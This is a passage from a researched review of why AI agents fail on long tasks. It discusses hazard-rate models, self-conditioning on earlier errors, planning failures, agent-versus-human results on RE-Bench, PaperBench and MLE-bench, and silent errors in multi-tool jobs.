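| 8 hours | 45% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

The 60:40 split and the half-lives are made up, and other mixtures would fit as well, but the example shows how the mismatch can arise. Unforgiving tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths and lower the 80% horizon. By eight hours the agent fails nearly all of them, so nearly all the remaining successes are on forgiving tasks, and these decline slowly. The average risk of failure among runs still on course drops from about 1% per minute to under 0.2%, although the risk never changes within any one task.

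Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. He later abandoned the constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which is slightly more flexible because it lets the rate rise or fall with time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failing falls as it gets further into a task. One possible reason is that an agent that has worked for an hour without going wrong has understood the problem.

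Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't support this conclusion. Whenever an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as GPT-5's is, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates reproduces the logistic curve exactly. Tasks on which the risk of failure rises as the agent works can reproduce it too. Measuring the curve more precisely would not distinguish between these possibilities.

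Repeated runs can help test whether an agent fails at a constant rate during a task. If it fails at a constant rate λ on a task of length t, the chance that two runs both succeed is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), the same as for one run of a task twice as long. This is true whatever the value of λ, so it also holds across a mix of tasks with different failure rates. The task length at which both runs succeed half the time should therefore be half the ordinary horizon, and the length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of it.

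The measured drop is smaller than a constant failure rate predicts. Zhao cites another analysis of METR's data, which found that requiring four successes out of four shortened the horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, averaged over models. Zhao's own estimates for five leading models in METR's first edition also show a smaller drop than predicted.

Taken literally, this means that the risk rises during a task. It could equally mean that the time a task takes a human is a poor measure of its difficulty for an AI, so that an agent nearly always passes some one-hour tasks and nearly always fails others. About two-thirds of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours had the same outcome in every GPT-5 run, which fits the second explanation well. Zhao doesn't rule out either explanation. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its result for METR's second edition depends on how METR obtained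 the human times. Zhao also has to assume that a half-hour task is like the first half hour of a longer one. This can't be tested with METR's data, because METR never gives an agent the same task at two lengths.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues built a task that could be any length. The prompt contains a dictionary in which each five-letter word stands for a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "river", which stands for 14, and "table", which stands for −30, the correct totals are 14 and then −16. The model needs no plan and no knowledge from its training, so any failure must come from an error in carrying out the steps.

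In the first test, seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, whereas the pⁿ model assumes it stays constant.

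A model's accuracy could fall over a long task because the conversation grows longer or because the model's own earlier mistakes lead to more. To separate these possible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that had a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

With a correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. This drop was smaller in larger models and almost vanished in those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the history, accuracy fell further, even in large models, and it fell more as they added more errors. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it occurs because a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors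 is most likely to continue with another error.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. The thinking versions of Qwen3 kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations: reinforcement learning may train models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, and these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they start fresh each turn. Asking ordinary models to check their answers did not fix the problem, but deleting earlier turns reduced it.

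Sinha and colleagues tested the leading models of 2025 with a different version of the test. They gave each model a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below converts that length into an error rate using the pⁿ formula.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,750 |
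| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

An early version of the introduction to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which Kellogg (2025) quoted in a Bluesky thread, gave a lower number for GPT-5, "over 1000 steps". The revised paper went through peer review for the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

GPT-5 did all 2,176 steps in one reply, without tools or feedback, and could correct itself while thinking. The sum can also be split into parts and added in any order, which is rarely true of a coding job. So the result shows that GPT-5 could do a very long series of easy operations, but not how well it would do over 2,000 rounds of acting and reading the outcome. The evidence that thinking removes self-conditioning comes from Qwen3. It probably applies to o1 and its successors too, because OpenAI also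 trained them with reinforcement learning to reason first, but Sinha and colleagues did not test this.

### Number of steps or amount of text

As a run gets longer, the agent takes more steps and has more text in its context. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effects of the two with 10,664 runs by nine models. Six were open models, from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3, and three were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

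In three of the four types of task, the model receives a series of simple instructions. It keeps account balances up to date, follows a variable through a chain of assignments or applies edits to a short string. Mittal presented the same series of 2 to 32 instructions in three ways:

- One instruction per turn, with the full history in view. Each doubling of the number of instructions multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64.
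- One instruction per turn, with a shortened history and a record of the current state. Each doubling multiplied the odds by about 0.50.
- All the instructions in a single prompt. Each doubling multiplied the odds by about 0.67, though success was lower to begin with.

Shortening the text made the decline steeper. It should have helped if the amount of text were the cause, so Mittal concludes that the cause is the number of dependent steps. This seems right for these tasks, but they were small. Thirty-two short instructions take up very little of a 200,000-token context window, so the result is weak evidence about runs that fill one. Shortening the history also removed material the models may have been using, which would hurt even if long texts were also harmful.

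Another experiment supports the opposite conclusion. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a test of web agents that succeeded on 40 to 50% of tasks. When the researchers who ran the test placed the same tasks inside a longer history of interactions, success fell below 10%, although the information the agents needed was still in the context window. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. This evidence is second-hand, but the experiment tests the effect of long context more directly than Mittal's because only the length of the history changed.

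Letting models take notes did not help either. *Beyond pass@1* tested ten open models with and without a scratchpad, whose contents went back into the prompt at every step. On tasks that take people more than half an hour, the scratchpad did not raise any model's average score, which gave credit for partly completed work, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's from 0.85 to 0.71. The models used up steps writing notes, which then took up room in their context.

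These results suggest that the contents of a long context cause the harm. A hundred turns of correct sums barely affected the largest models, while agents with a long browsing history lost track of their task. Shortening the history can help or hurt, depending on what is removed. Deleting past answers reduced self-conditioning in the running-sum test because those answers were often wrong, but models did worse in Mittal's tasks when part of their history was removed.

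### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

If agents failed only because of independent slips, doubling the number of steps would square the success rate. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks of one length would succeed on 81% of tasks twice as long. Several of the experiments provide data to check this prediction.

Mittal reports that this kind of decline was the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But it fits the fourth type of task badly, which is the type most like real agent work. In it, the agent must follow a hidden chain of links with tool calls, and each call reveals only where the next link leads.

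| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Squaring Qwen2.5-72B's 87% success rate predicts 76% at 16 links, but the actual rate was 13%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 20% when the number of links doubled. The smallest model in the table did better at 16 links than at 4, which accumulating errors can't explain. All the rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 attempts. Chance could explain some of the irregularities, but it is very unlikely to explain a fall from 87% to 13%.

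In the study's longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal takes this as a sign that the failure rate rises during a run, and reports that agents rarely recovered after a first error. But if a correct operation on an already wrong balance counts as a mistake, uncorrected early errors would produce the same fall even if the failure rate stayed constant.

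Mittal's forecasts are harder to accept. Mittal projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100 from an average per-step reliability of 0.61. But multiplying that reliability across steps gives about 2% at 8 steps and effectively zero at 100. The published figures may be averages over many pairs of model and task, some with reliability close to 1, which would flatten the curve just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks does. The study is a single-author preprint, and its nine models include none of the reasoning models OpenAI released between o1 and GPT-5.

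*Beyond pass@1* is the largest of these experiments, with 23,392 runs on 396 tasks, but it covers only open models. With the ordinary scaffold, average success was 76% on tasks that take a human up to five minutes, 60% at 5 to 30 minutes, 51% at 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer tasks. According to the paper, success declines faster than the independent-slip model predicts. For example, Mistral Nemo's success rate was predicted to fall from 54% on the shortest tasks to 29% on 5-to-30-minute tasks, but it fell to 12%. Qwen3 30B's was predicted to fall from 76% to 33% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, assuming these have four times as many steps as the shortest tasks, but it fell to 22%.

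The paper's results don't generally support this. Under the same assumption of four times as many steps, eight of the ten models did better at the third length than the formula predicts. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 63%, compared with a predicted 30%. The average over all models then stayed level from the third length to the fourth, whereas a constant failure rate would have lowered it sharply.

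The type of work mattered more than its length. With credit for finished parts of a task, coding scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while coding tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25. This is consistent with Mittal's view that the number of steps matters, and it shows that the time a task takes a person can be a poor measure of how hard it is for an agent.

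*Beyond pass@1* also tries to identify the step at which a run collapses, which it calls the meltdown onset point. The method looks at an agent's last five tool calls and computes their entropy, a measure of how varied they are:

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of the calls that went to tool i. H is 0 if all five calls use the same tool and 2.32 if each uses a different one. A run counts as melting down once H exceeds 1.711 and is higher than it was five steps earlier. On the longest tasks, this happened in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs, typically at step 17, and in 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, typically at step 24. The other eight models' rates were between 0% and 4%.

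DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also did best on those tasks by partial credit. The paper calls this a paradox and suggests that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. But the measure probably flags a good deal of normal work, which would also explain the result. Five calls can exceed an entropy of 1.711 only if they use at least four different tools, and an agent can do that by listing a folder, reading a file, editing it and running the tests. The measure probably also misses the most familiar kind of collapse, because an agent stuck on one repeated command has an entropy of zero. The onset steps are therefore weak evidence of when runs break down.

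The experiment with the most relevant agents is the HORIZON benchmark, which Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) present in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They collected over 3,100 runs of GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of GPT-5) and Claude Sonnet 4 on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They measure a task's length by the fewest useful actions needed to complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't make the task count as longer. For example, buying headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together.

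Success eventually dropped abruptly in all four settings. On robot tasks it declined steeply from the start, while on the others it held up or declined slowly at first. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few additions, but it lasted longer on operating-system and database tasks. No single number of steps marked the limit, even for the same model.

### Slips or bad plans

Simple slips seem unlikely to be the main reason GPT-5 fails at longer tasks. At one error in 9,750, it could do about 6,800 look-ups and additions before its chance of making no errors fell to 50%. On METR's tasks, its success rate falls to 50% when the work would take a human 137 minutes, which an agent probably completes in a few hundred tool calls at most. The comparison is rough because a tool call can involve many small operations, but it suggests that agents fail long tasks at harder steps, such as choosing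 an approach or interpreting a confusing error message.

Self-conditioning seems a less likely explanation for the reasoning models' failures than for GPT-4o's, but the Qwen3 result does not rule it out. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tests, including one of online shopping. In a coding job, an earlier mistake is in the files as well as the transcript, so thinking afresh about the next step does not help much if that step builds on a faulty function.

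Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failed runs by cause. Planning errors, such as dividing the job into the wrong parts, accounted for a large share. Forgotten constraints were another major cause, and often the instruction was still in the context window but the agent had stopped following it. The researchers checked the model's labels on only 40 runs. Two human experts agreed moderately well on a shared set of 40 (0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and agreement between the model and one human annotator was 0.84. That is enough to trust the broad picture, but the exact shares could easily be off.

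HORIZON can't fully separate planning from length, because a task with more parts also needs a more complicated plan. GPT-5 lasted for thousands of steps in the running-sum test, where the prompt supplied the plan, but the agents in HORIZON had to make their own plans, and their success collapsed after a few added parts. The two tests differ in many other ways, including the size of the GPT-5 model, but the contrast fits the view that planning limited the agents more than length did.

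TravelPlanner tests whether a model can plan a trip of several days under many constraints at once. Albayaydh and colleagues report that GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6% of the time, although it satisfied individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and reasoning models that used outside programs to check the plans reached about 65%. Much of the improvement came from catching bad plans before anyone carried them out.

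## What extra hours bought in contests with fixed time limits

An agent that can find and repair its own mistakes should do better the longer it works. Several research groups have tested this by giving agents open-ended jobs in which the score could keep rising, then checking how it changed with the time allowed. In two of these contests, people did the same job, and the agents started faster but the people gained more from the later hours.

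### RE-Bench

In 2024 Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench, the source of the seven machine-learning research problems in METR's suite. One is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Another is to fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents used o1-preview or one of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some ran in AIDE, a scaffold that searches a tree of candidate programs.

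Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University, gives the results as ratios of average scores:

| Total time per problem | Best agents compared with people |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Agents scored four times as high |
| 8 hours | People scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | People scored twice as high |

Between 2 and 32 hours, the experts' average score grew by a factor eight times as large as the agents' did. Results varied by problem. On some, the agents already matched the experts, and they could write custom kernels faster than any expert.

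However, the time budget in RE-Bench is the time limit for one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts, and only the best attempt counts. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 32-hour human result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. The rise in human scores from 8 to 32 hours therefore shows how far the best of four attempts exceeds a typical one, and is little evidence of what one expert would do with 24 more hours.

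The two-hour figure has a different problem, which is that it probably exaggerates the agents' early lead. According to the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR recorded the score people had reached at each hour, so the human score at two hours presumably comes from partway through an eight-hour attempt. Someone with eight hours can spend the first two reading and setting up. The best evidence that people used additional time well comes from the period between two and eight hours, when each person was still working on the same solution.

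### Rebuilding a paper's results

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set a longer task. It asked OpenAI's o1 and five other models to reproduce the main results of 20 recent machine-learning papers by writing code from scratch. The agents could search the web but not look at the original authors' code. Reproducing each paper would take an expert at least several days.

After each attempt, Starace and colleagues copied the agent's files to a fresh machine and ran them. o3-mini then graded the work against a checklist that the researchers had written with one of the paper's authors. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 requirements of three types: the code is correct, the experiment ran, and the result agrees with the paper. Each requirement is marked pass or fail, and the final score is a weighted average of those marks. On a separate set of attempts that people had graded by hand,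 o3-mini scored 0.83 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement with the human grades.

In the main test, agents had up to 12 hours but could stop sooner, and every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did. Starace and colleagues therefore built a second scaffold, which had no tool for ending the attempt and prompted the model at every turn to take only the next step.

| Model | Free to stop | Unable to stop |
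|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

o1's score nearly doubled, but Claude's fell. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. Because the second scaffold changed the prompts as well as the stopping rule, the table can't show how much of o1's gain came from the additional hours.

Starace and colleagues let o1 work for 36 hours and graded its files as they stood after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. On the four papers that people also attempted, o1's score rose quickly in the first hour and then hardly moved. Over all 20 papers, it averaged 24.4% with 12 hours and 26.0% with 36.

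The people were eight current or former PhD students in machine learning. They scored little in the first hours, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and o1 led for most of the first day. They overtook it after 24 hours. On three of the papers they continued to 48 hours and scored 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

The conditions favoured the humans in some ways. Three people attempted each paper, and only the best attempt continued after the first week, whereas o1's score is an average over its runs. The people worked part-time over four weeks and could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. But these advantages don't explain why o1's own score stopped rising.

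*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) limited agents to one hour on a cheaper version of *PaperBench* that grades only the code, because more time had made so little difference.

### Why o1 levelled off

The three types of requirement show where o1 got stuck. The human column covers only three papers.

| Requirement | o1, 12 hours | o1, 36 hours | Best human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is correct | 43.3% | 42.4% | 72.4% |
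| Experiment ran | 4.5% | 7.4% | 20.4% |
| Result agrees with the paper | 0.0% | 1.4% | 8.9% |

o1 wrote a lot of code early on, and the additional 24 hours did not improve it. They helped slightly with running the experiments, which is most of the work in reproducing a paper. The scripts that agents handed in ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours. Many of them must have crashed, skipped experiments or run them on a tiny scale.

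Starace and colleagues blame poor strategy. The models could write sensible plans with many steps but did not carry them out, and none produced a strategy for making the best use of the limited time. This explanation fits the evidence that long tasks fail more through bad planning than through slips, but the experiment does not rule out at least two other causes.

One explanation for why the agents fell behind people is a lack of feedback. The agents never saw the checklist, so they had to judge for themselves what was missing. On most RE-Bench problems, an agent can use a scoring function to see whether a change has helped. Agents fell behind people on RE-Bench too, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation.

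In a 36-hour run, o1 may also have known its early work only from the files it had left behind, because the *PaperBench* scaffold deleted the oldest messages, apart from the instructions, when the context window was nearly full. Starace and colleagues did not test a scaffold with better memory, but they expected better scaffolds to raise the scores.

### More tokens on METR's tasks

METR has looked for a similar plateau on its own tasks, measuring the budget in tokens instead of hours. In November 2025 it allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had given any model. The model's performance improved only modestly after the first 5 million tokens.

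METR runs the test once, with the full token budget. To estimate the time horizon at a smaller budget, it counts every attempt still unfinished at that point as a failure and recalculates. If an agent submits a correct solution after 3 million tokens, the attempt is a failure at 2 million and a success at 4 million. The curve of time horizon against token budget flattens once few of the unfinished attempts will succeed.

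This is a different kind of plateau from o1's. On METR's tasks an agent can submit an answer and stop, and most agents had presumably done so long before they reached 32 million tokens. The flat curve is good evidence that the token allowance wasn't holding them back, but it isn't evidence of what they would have achieved if METR had rejected wrong answers and made them continue.

The curve may also understate what an agent could do with a small budget. For some models it rises slightly at the very end, when the scaffold reminds the agent to submit because its tokens are running out. Some agents evidently had a working solution they hadn't submitted, and with a smaller budget the reminder would have come sooner.

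The figure of 5 million isn't a general threshold. METR's scaffold used more tokens per action with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because of how METR had to connect to the model, and METR warns against comparing token counts between models. In June 2025, METR gave two versions of DeepSeek-R1 8 million tokens per attempt and four other DeepSeek and Qwen models 2 million. It expected that, of the six, only Qwen2.5-72B would have benefited substantially from more tokens.

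METR also tried two scaffolds that might have suited long runs better. A simple one with automatic compaction seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and OpenAI's Codex scaffold did much worse, with an estimated horizon of less than an hour. These trials used a slightly different set of tasks, and METR had spent far more effort on its usual scaffold, so they don't show whether compaction helps.

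GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two projects, a stargazing guide and a text adventure game, that would take a programmer more than 20 hours. An early version of the model made three of the five attempts. One attempt at the stargazing guide got notably further than GPT-5 had.

### Starting again or carrying on

An agent can use extra hours either to continue the same attempt or to start over several times and keep the best result, as in RE-Bench.

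The gains from restarting shrink predictably. Suppose an agent's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 points and a standard deviation of 10, and someone can always identify the best attempt.

| Number of attempts | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 46 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 8 | 54 |
| 16 | 58 |

The first doubling of the total time adds almost six points, and the fourth adds about three and a half. The agent can't use what it learned in one attempt in another. An agent that continues a single attempt isn't limited in this way because it can build on its earlier work, but it also keeps its early mistakes.

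Restarts help even less when attempts tend to fail on the same tasks, as GPT-5's did in METR's suite. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Zhang and colleagues report that o1-preview, working in AIDE with 24 hours per attempt, did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts, and so eight times the computing, it earned at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions, only about twice the single-attempt rate. If its chance of a medal had been the same in every competition, eight attempts would have earned at least one medal in 77% of them.

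Restarting still seems to have been the better choice for o1 on *PaperBench*, which lists the score of every run. A single 36-hour run on each paper averaged 26.0%, while taking the best of o1's three 12-hour runs on each paper gives an average of 29.8%. Choosing the best of three raised o1's 12-hour average by more than five points, and similar selection among the human attempts probably accounts for some of the humans' lead of nearly 15 points.

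But an agent working alone could not have earned those additional points, because it would have needed the hidden checklist to know which of its three attempts was best. METR ran into an extreme version of this problem when it estimated the time horizon of a hypothetical composite agent that matches whichever tested agent did best on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR notes that the composite benefits from choosing the luckiest agent after the results are in, and doubts that anyone could build an agent nearly as good with only one attempt per task.

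### Twenty-four hours in 2026

Two studies from 2026 repeated contests of this kind with newer models and a full day per task. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on all 20 *PaperBench* papers, using the same two scaffolds as Starace and colleagues, plus their own, AiScientist.

| Model | Scaffold | Score | Cost per paper |
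|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Free to stop | 19.3% | $6.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Unable to stop | 20.6% | $27.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AiScientist | 30.5% | $15.67 |
| GLM-5 | Free to stop | 22.6% | $4.90 |
| GLM-5 | Unable to stop | 22.4% | $54.90 |
| GLM-5 | AiScientist | 33.7% | $12.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 29.5% | $33.05 |

Forcing GLM-5 to continue cost eleven times as much and brought no gain. The plateau remained with a simple scaffold. The scores can't be compared closely with o1's 26.0%, because Chen and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.4, as the grader. Still, a much newer OpenAI model scored 29.5%, which doesn't suggest that long replication jobs have become easy.

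AiScientist did better at moderate cost. Its coordinating agent hands work to specialists, and all of them record their plans, experiments and diagnoses of failures in shared files, so a specialist that starts ten hours into the job can read what earlier ones tried. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared files, the *PaperBench* score fell by 6.4 points, and the share of attempts that earned a medal on a smaller version of MLE-bench fell by 31.8 points. The removal hurt later rounds of improvement more than the first working version, which supports the idea that lost history contributes to the plateau.

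Chen and colleagues also describe a run that kept improving for 23 hours on the task of detecting insults in online comments. Over 74 rounds of experiments, AiScientist beat its previous best 18 times and raised its score from 0.903 to 0.982, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is very different from o1's flat line, but it is a single example. The final score is also likely to be too high, because the agent used the same data to choose between its own solutions over the 74 rounds.

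Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, doubt that elaborate scaffolds are necessary. They gave GLM-5.2, a newer version of the same model, 24 hours on each of 29 MLE-bench competitions and compared several ways of using the time:

- One continuous session. The scaffold, which they call Malena, briefly prompts the model to carry on whenever it stops.
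- Independent restarts. Each session lasts up to six hours and starts with no knowledge of the others.
- A chain. Each session improves on the solution from the one before.
- Two kinds of search, which choose which earlier solution the next session should improve.

The continuous session earned the most medals. Its lead over every alternative was statistically significant, though the confidence interval for the closest comparison went as low as 0.4 percentage points. It was not clearly better than the two kinds of search in the share of human competitors it beat. Independent restarts began strongly and then slowed, as expected when picking the best of several attempts.

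Independent restarts also lost more by choosing the wrong entry. MLE-bench hides the final test score, so an agent has to choose its entry by its validation score, measured on data held back from training. With independent restarts, the chosen entry beat a share of human competitors 6.8 percentage points lower than the best available entry did. In the continuous session, the gap was 1.9 points. Brilliantov and colleagues think the continuous session lost less because it can test every solution in the same way, which makes its validation scores easier to compare than those from separate sessions.

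Agents running three parallel sessions on one machine had trouble choosing their best entries. On 14 competitions, the best entries from three sessions beat 71.8% of human competitors, compared with 69.3% for one session. The entries the agents chose themselves beat 67.8% with three sessions and 66.5% with one, a difference well within the margin of error.

Continuing beat restarting for GLM-5.2, whereas restarting worked better for o1 on *PaperBench*. GLM-5.2 being a newer model presumably explains part of the difference, but the tasks also differ. Unlike a paper replication, a competition entry gives the agent a number to improve after every experiment. The o1 comparison also assumed that the best restart was always chosen, an advantage that agents on MLE-bench did not have.

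The two 2026 studies disagree about AiScientist. Brilliantov and colleagues compared it and three other elaborate scaffolds with Malena, using the same models, hardware and time limits, and none of the four did better than Malena with any of the larger models. They suggest that long context windows have made special memory arrangements less important. This casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' explanation for competitions, but Brilliantov and colleagues did not run *PaperBench*, where the case for shared files is probably stronger because useful feedback comes so late.

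Brilliantov and colleagues tested only models they could run on their own machines, which excludes the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The smaller Gemma 4 31B was the exception to Malena's record. It had a higher average with MLEvolve, a scaffold that directs the model's search, though the difference in medals was within the margin of error.

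## Tasks that combine browsers, databases, simulators and containers

In the contests with fixed time limits, agents mostly stayed in one container, where they wrote and ran code. Many ordinary jobs use several programs. For example, an agent might copy a figure from a website into a company database, then use it in a simulation on another machine. The agent can introduce an error each time it moves the figure, and the receiving program will often accept it without an error message.

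### From calls between answers to calls during reasoning

When o1 gained function calling in December 2024, each call interrupted its reasoning. The developer supplied a list of functions and their arguments. o1 replied with a call and stopped, and the developer's program ran the function and sent the result back in a new request. According to OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*, Chat Completions, the interface most developers then used, does not preserve a model's reasoning between requests. If o1 had planned to look up an order and then check the refund rules, the new request contained the order but not o1's plan to check the rules next.

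When OpenAI trained o3, it kept the model's reasoning between tool calls until the model answered the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. Before replying, o3 can search for utility data, write a forecast in Python, draw a graph and search again if the data fall short. Developers got the same ability through a newer interface, described in OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025). The same update added a background mode, so that a dropped connection no longer ended a job lasting several minutes, and support for MCP, an open protocol that lets a model use tools on outside servers such as Shopify's or Stripe's.

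In OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, keeping the reasoning improved results on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench by about 3% with the same prompt and set-up. The gain may be small because a coding agent can reread its files to see what it has done. Losing the reasoning could do more harm in a job that leaves fewer traces, though OpenAI gives no figure for one. The result also bears on self-conditioning, the tendency of a model's old mistakes to cause new ones. One proposed reason why reasoning models resist it is that they start fresh each turn. o3 now keeps its reasoning between tool calls within a turn, and on SWE-bench the benefit seems to have outweighed any harm.

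With ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, OpenAI combined tools that had belonged to separate products. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* explains that Operator could click through websites but couldn't analyse data, while Deep Research could read the web but couldn't interact with it. The new agent had a visual browser, a text browser, a command line and direct connections to other software. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* quotes OpenAI's description of a typical sequence, in which the model downloads a file from a web page, changes it with a command and looks at the result in the browser. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview with the developers, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, mentions run times of up to an hour but gives no success rate.

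OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) claims that GPT-5 can reliably chain dozens of tool calls, both in sequence and in parallel. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI API Error "function_call was provided without its required reasoning item"*, reports that o3 rarely made parallel calls in the developer's program but GPT-5 often made five to ten at once, and that the program began to fail with an error about missing reasoning.

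GPT-5 scored higher than o3 on SWE-bench Verified while making 45% fewer tool calls. The number of calls in a run is therefore a poor measure of how much work an agent has done.

### One job across four tools

Suppose an engineer at a water company writes: "The manufacturer has changed the rating of pump 17. Update our database, rerun the storm simulation and tell me whether the tank overflows." The database lists the pump at 12 litres per second. The simulated storm pours 20 litres per second into the tank for an hour, and the tank holds 30 cubic metres. A correct run goes like this:

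1. In the browser, the agent finds the new rating, 36 cubic metres per hour.
2. It converts this to 10 litres per second, the unit that the database uses, and updates the record.
3. In a container, it exports the pump data to a file and runs the simulation. The tank gains 20 − 10 = 10 litres per second, or 36 cubic metres in an hour, which is 6 more than it can hold.
4. The agent reports that the tank overflows.

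Here are four mistakes that would each lead to the opposite answer:

| Mistake | What happens next | Water in the simulated tank |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters 36 without converting it | The database accepts the number | None, because the pump outpaces the storm |
| It updates pump 71 instead of pump 17 | The database confirms that one record has changed | 28.8 cubic metres |
| It forgets to export the new data | The simulation runs normally on the old file | 28.8 cubic metres |
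| The simulation stops after 45 minutes of the storm, and the agent takes the last line as the final result | The agent writes its report | 27 cubic metres |

Each of these mistakes can occur without an error message. The database can check that a rating is a number, but it has no record of the manufacturer's published rating to compare it with. The simulation can finish successfully on outdated data. A missing bracket in the database call would do less harm, because the call would fail and the agent could try again.

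The agent could catch all four mistakes by reading the record back, checking the date of the exported file and confirming that the simulation covered the full hour. These checks lengthen the run, and the tools don't require them. A careful report would also include the rating and the water level, since an engineer would probably question a small pump rated at 36 litres per second.

### Which tool errors became rare

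Malformed calls, which break the format the receiving program expects, were once common. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched complex formats less than 40% of the time. Training raised this to 93% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That is still too low for a long run, because an agent would get 20 complex calls in a row right only 23% of the time.

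OpenAI closed the gap with constrained decoding. A model writes one token at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it gives to all the tokens it knows. Before each choice, OpenAI's software sets the probability of any token the format doesn't allow to zero, so if the next item has to be a number, the model can't write a word. With this constraint, GPT-4o scored 100%. A call could still break if the reply reached its length limit, and in 2024 the guarantee did not cover calls made in parallel.

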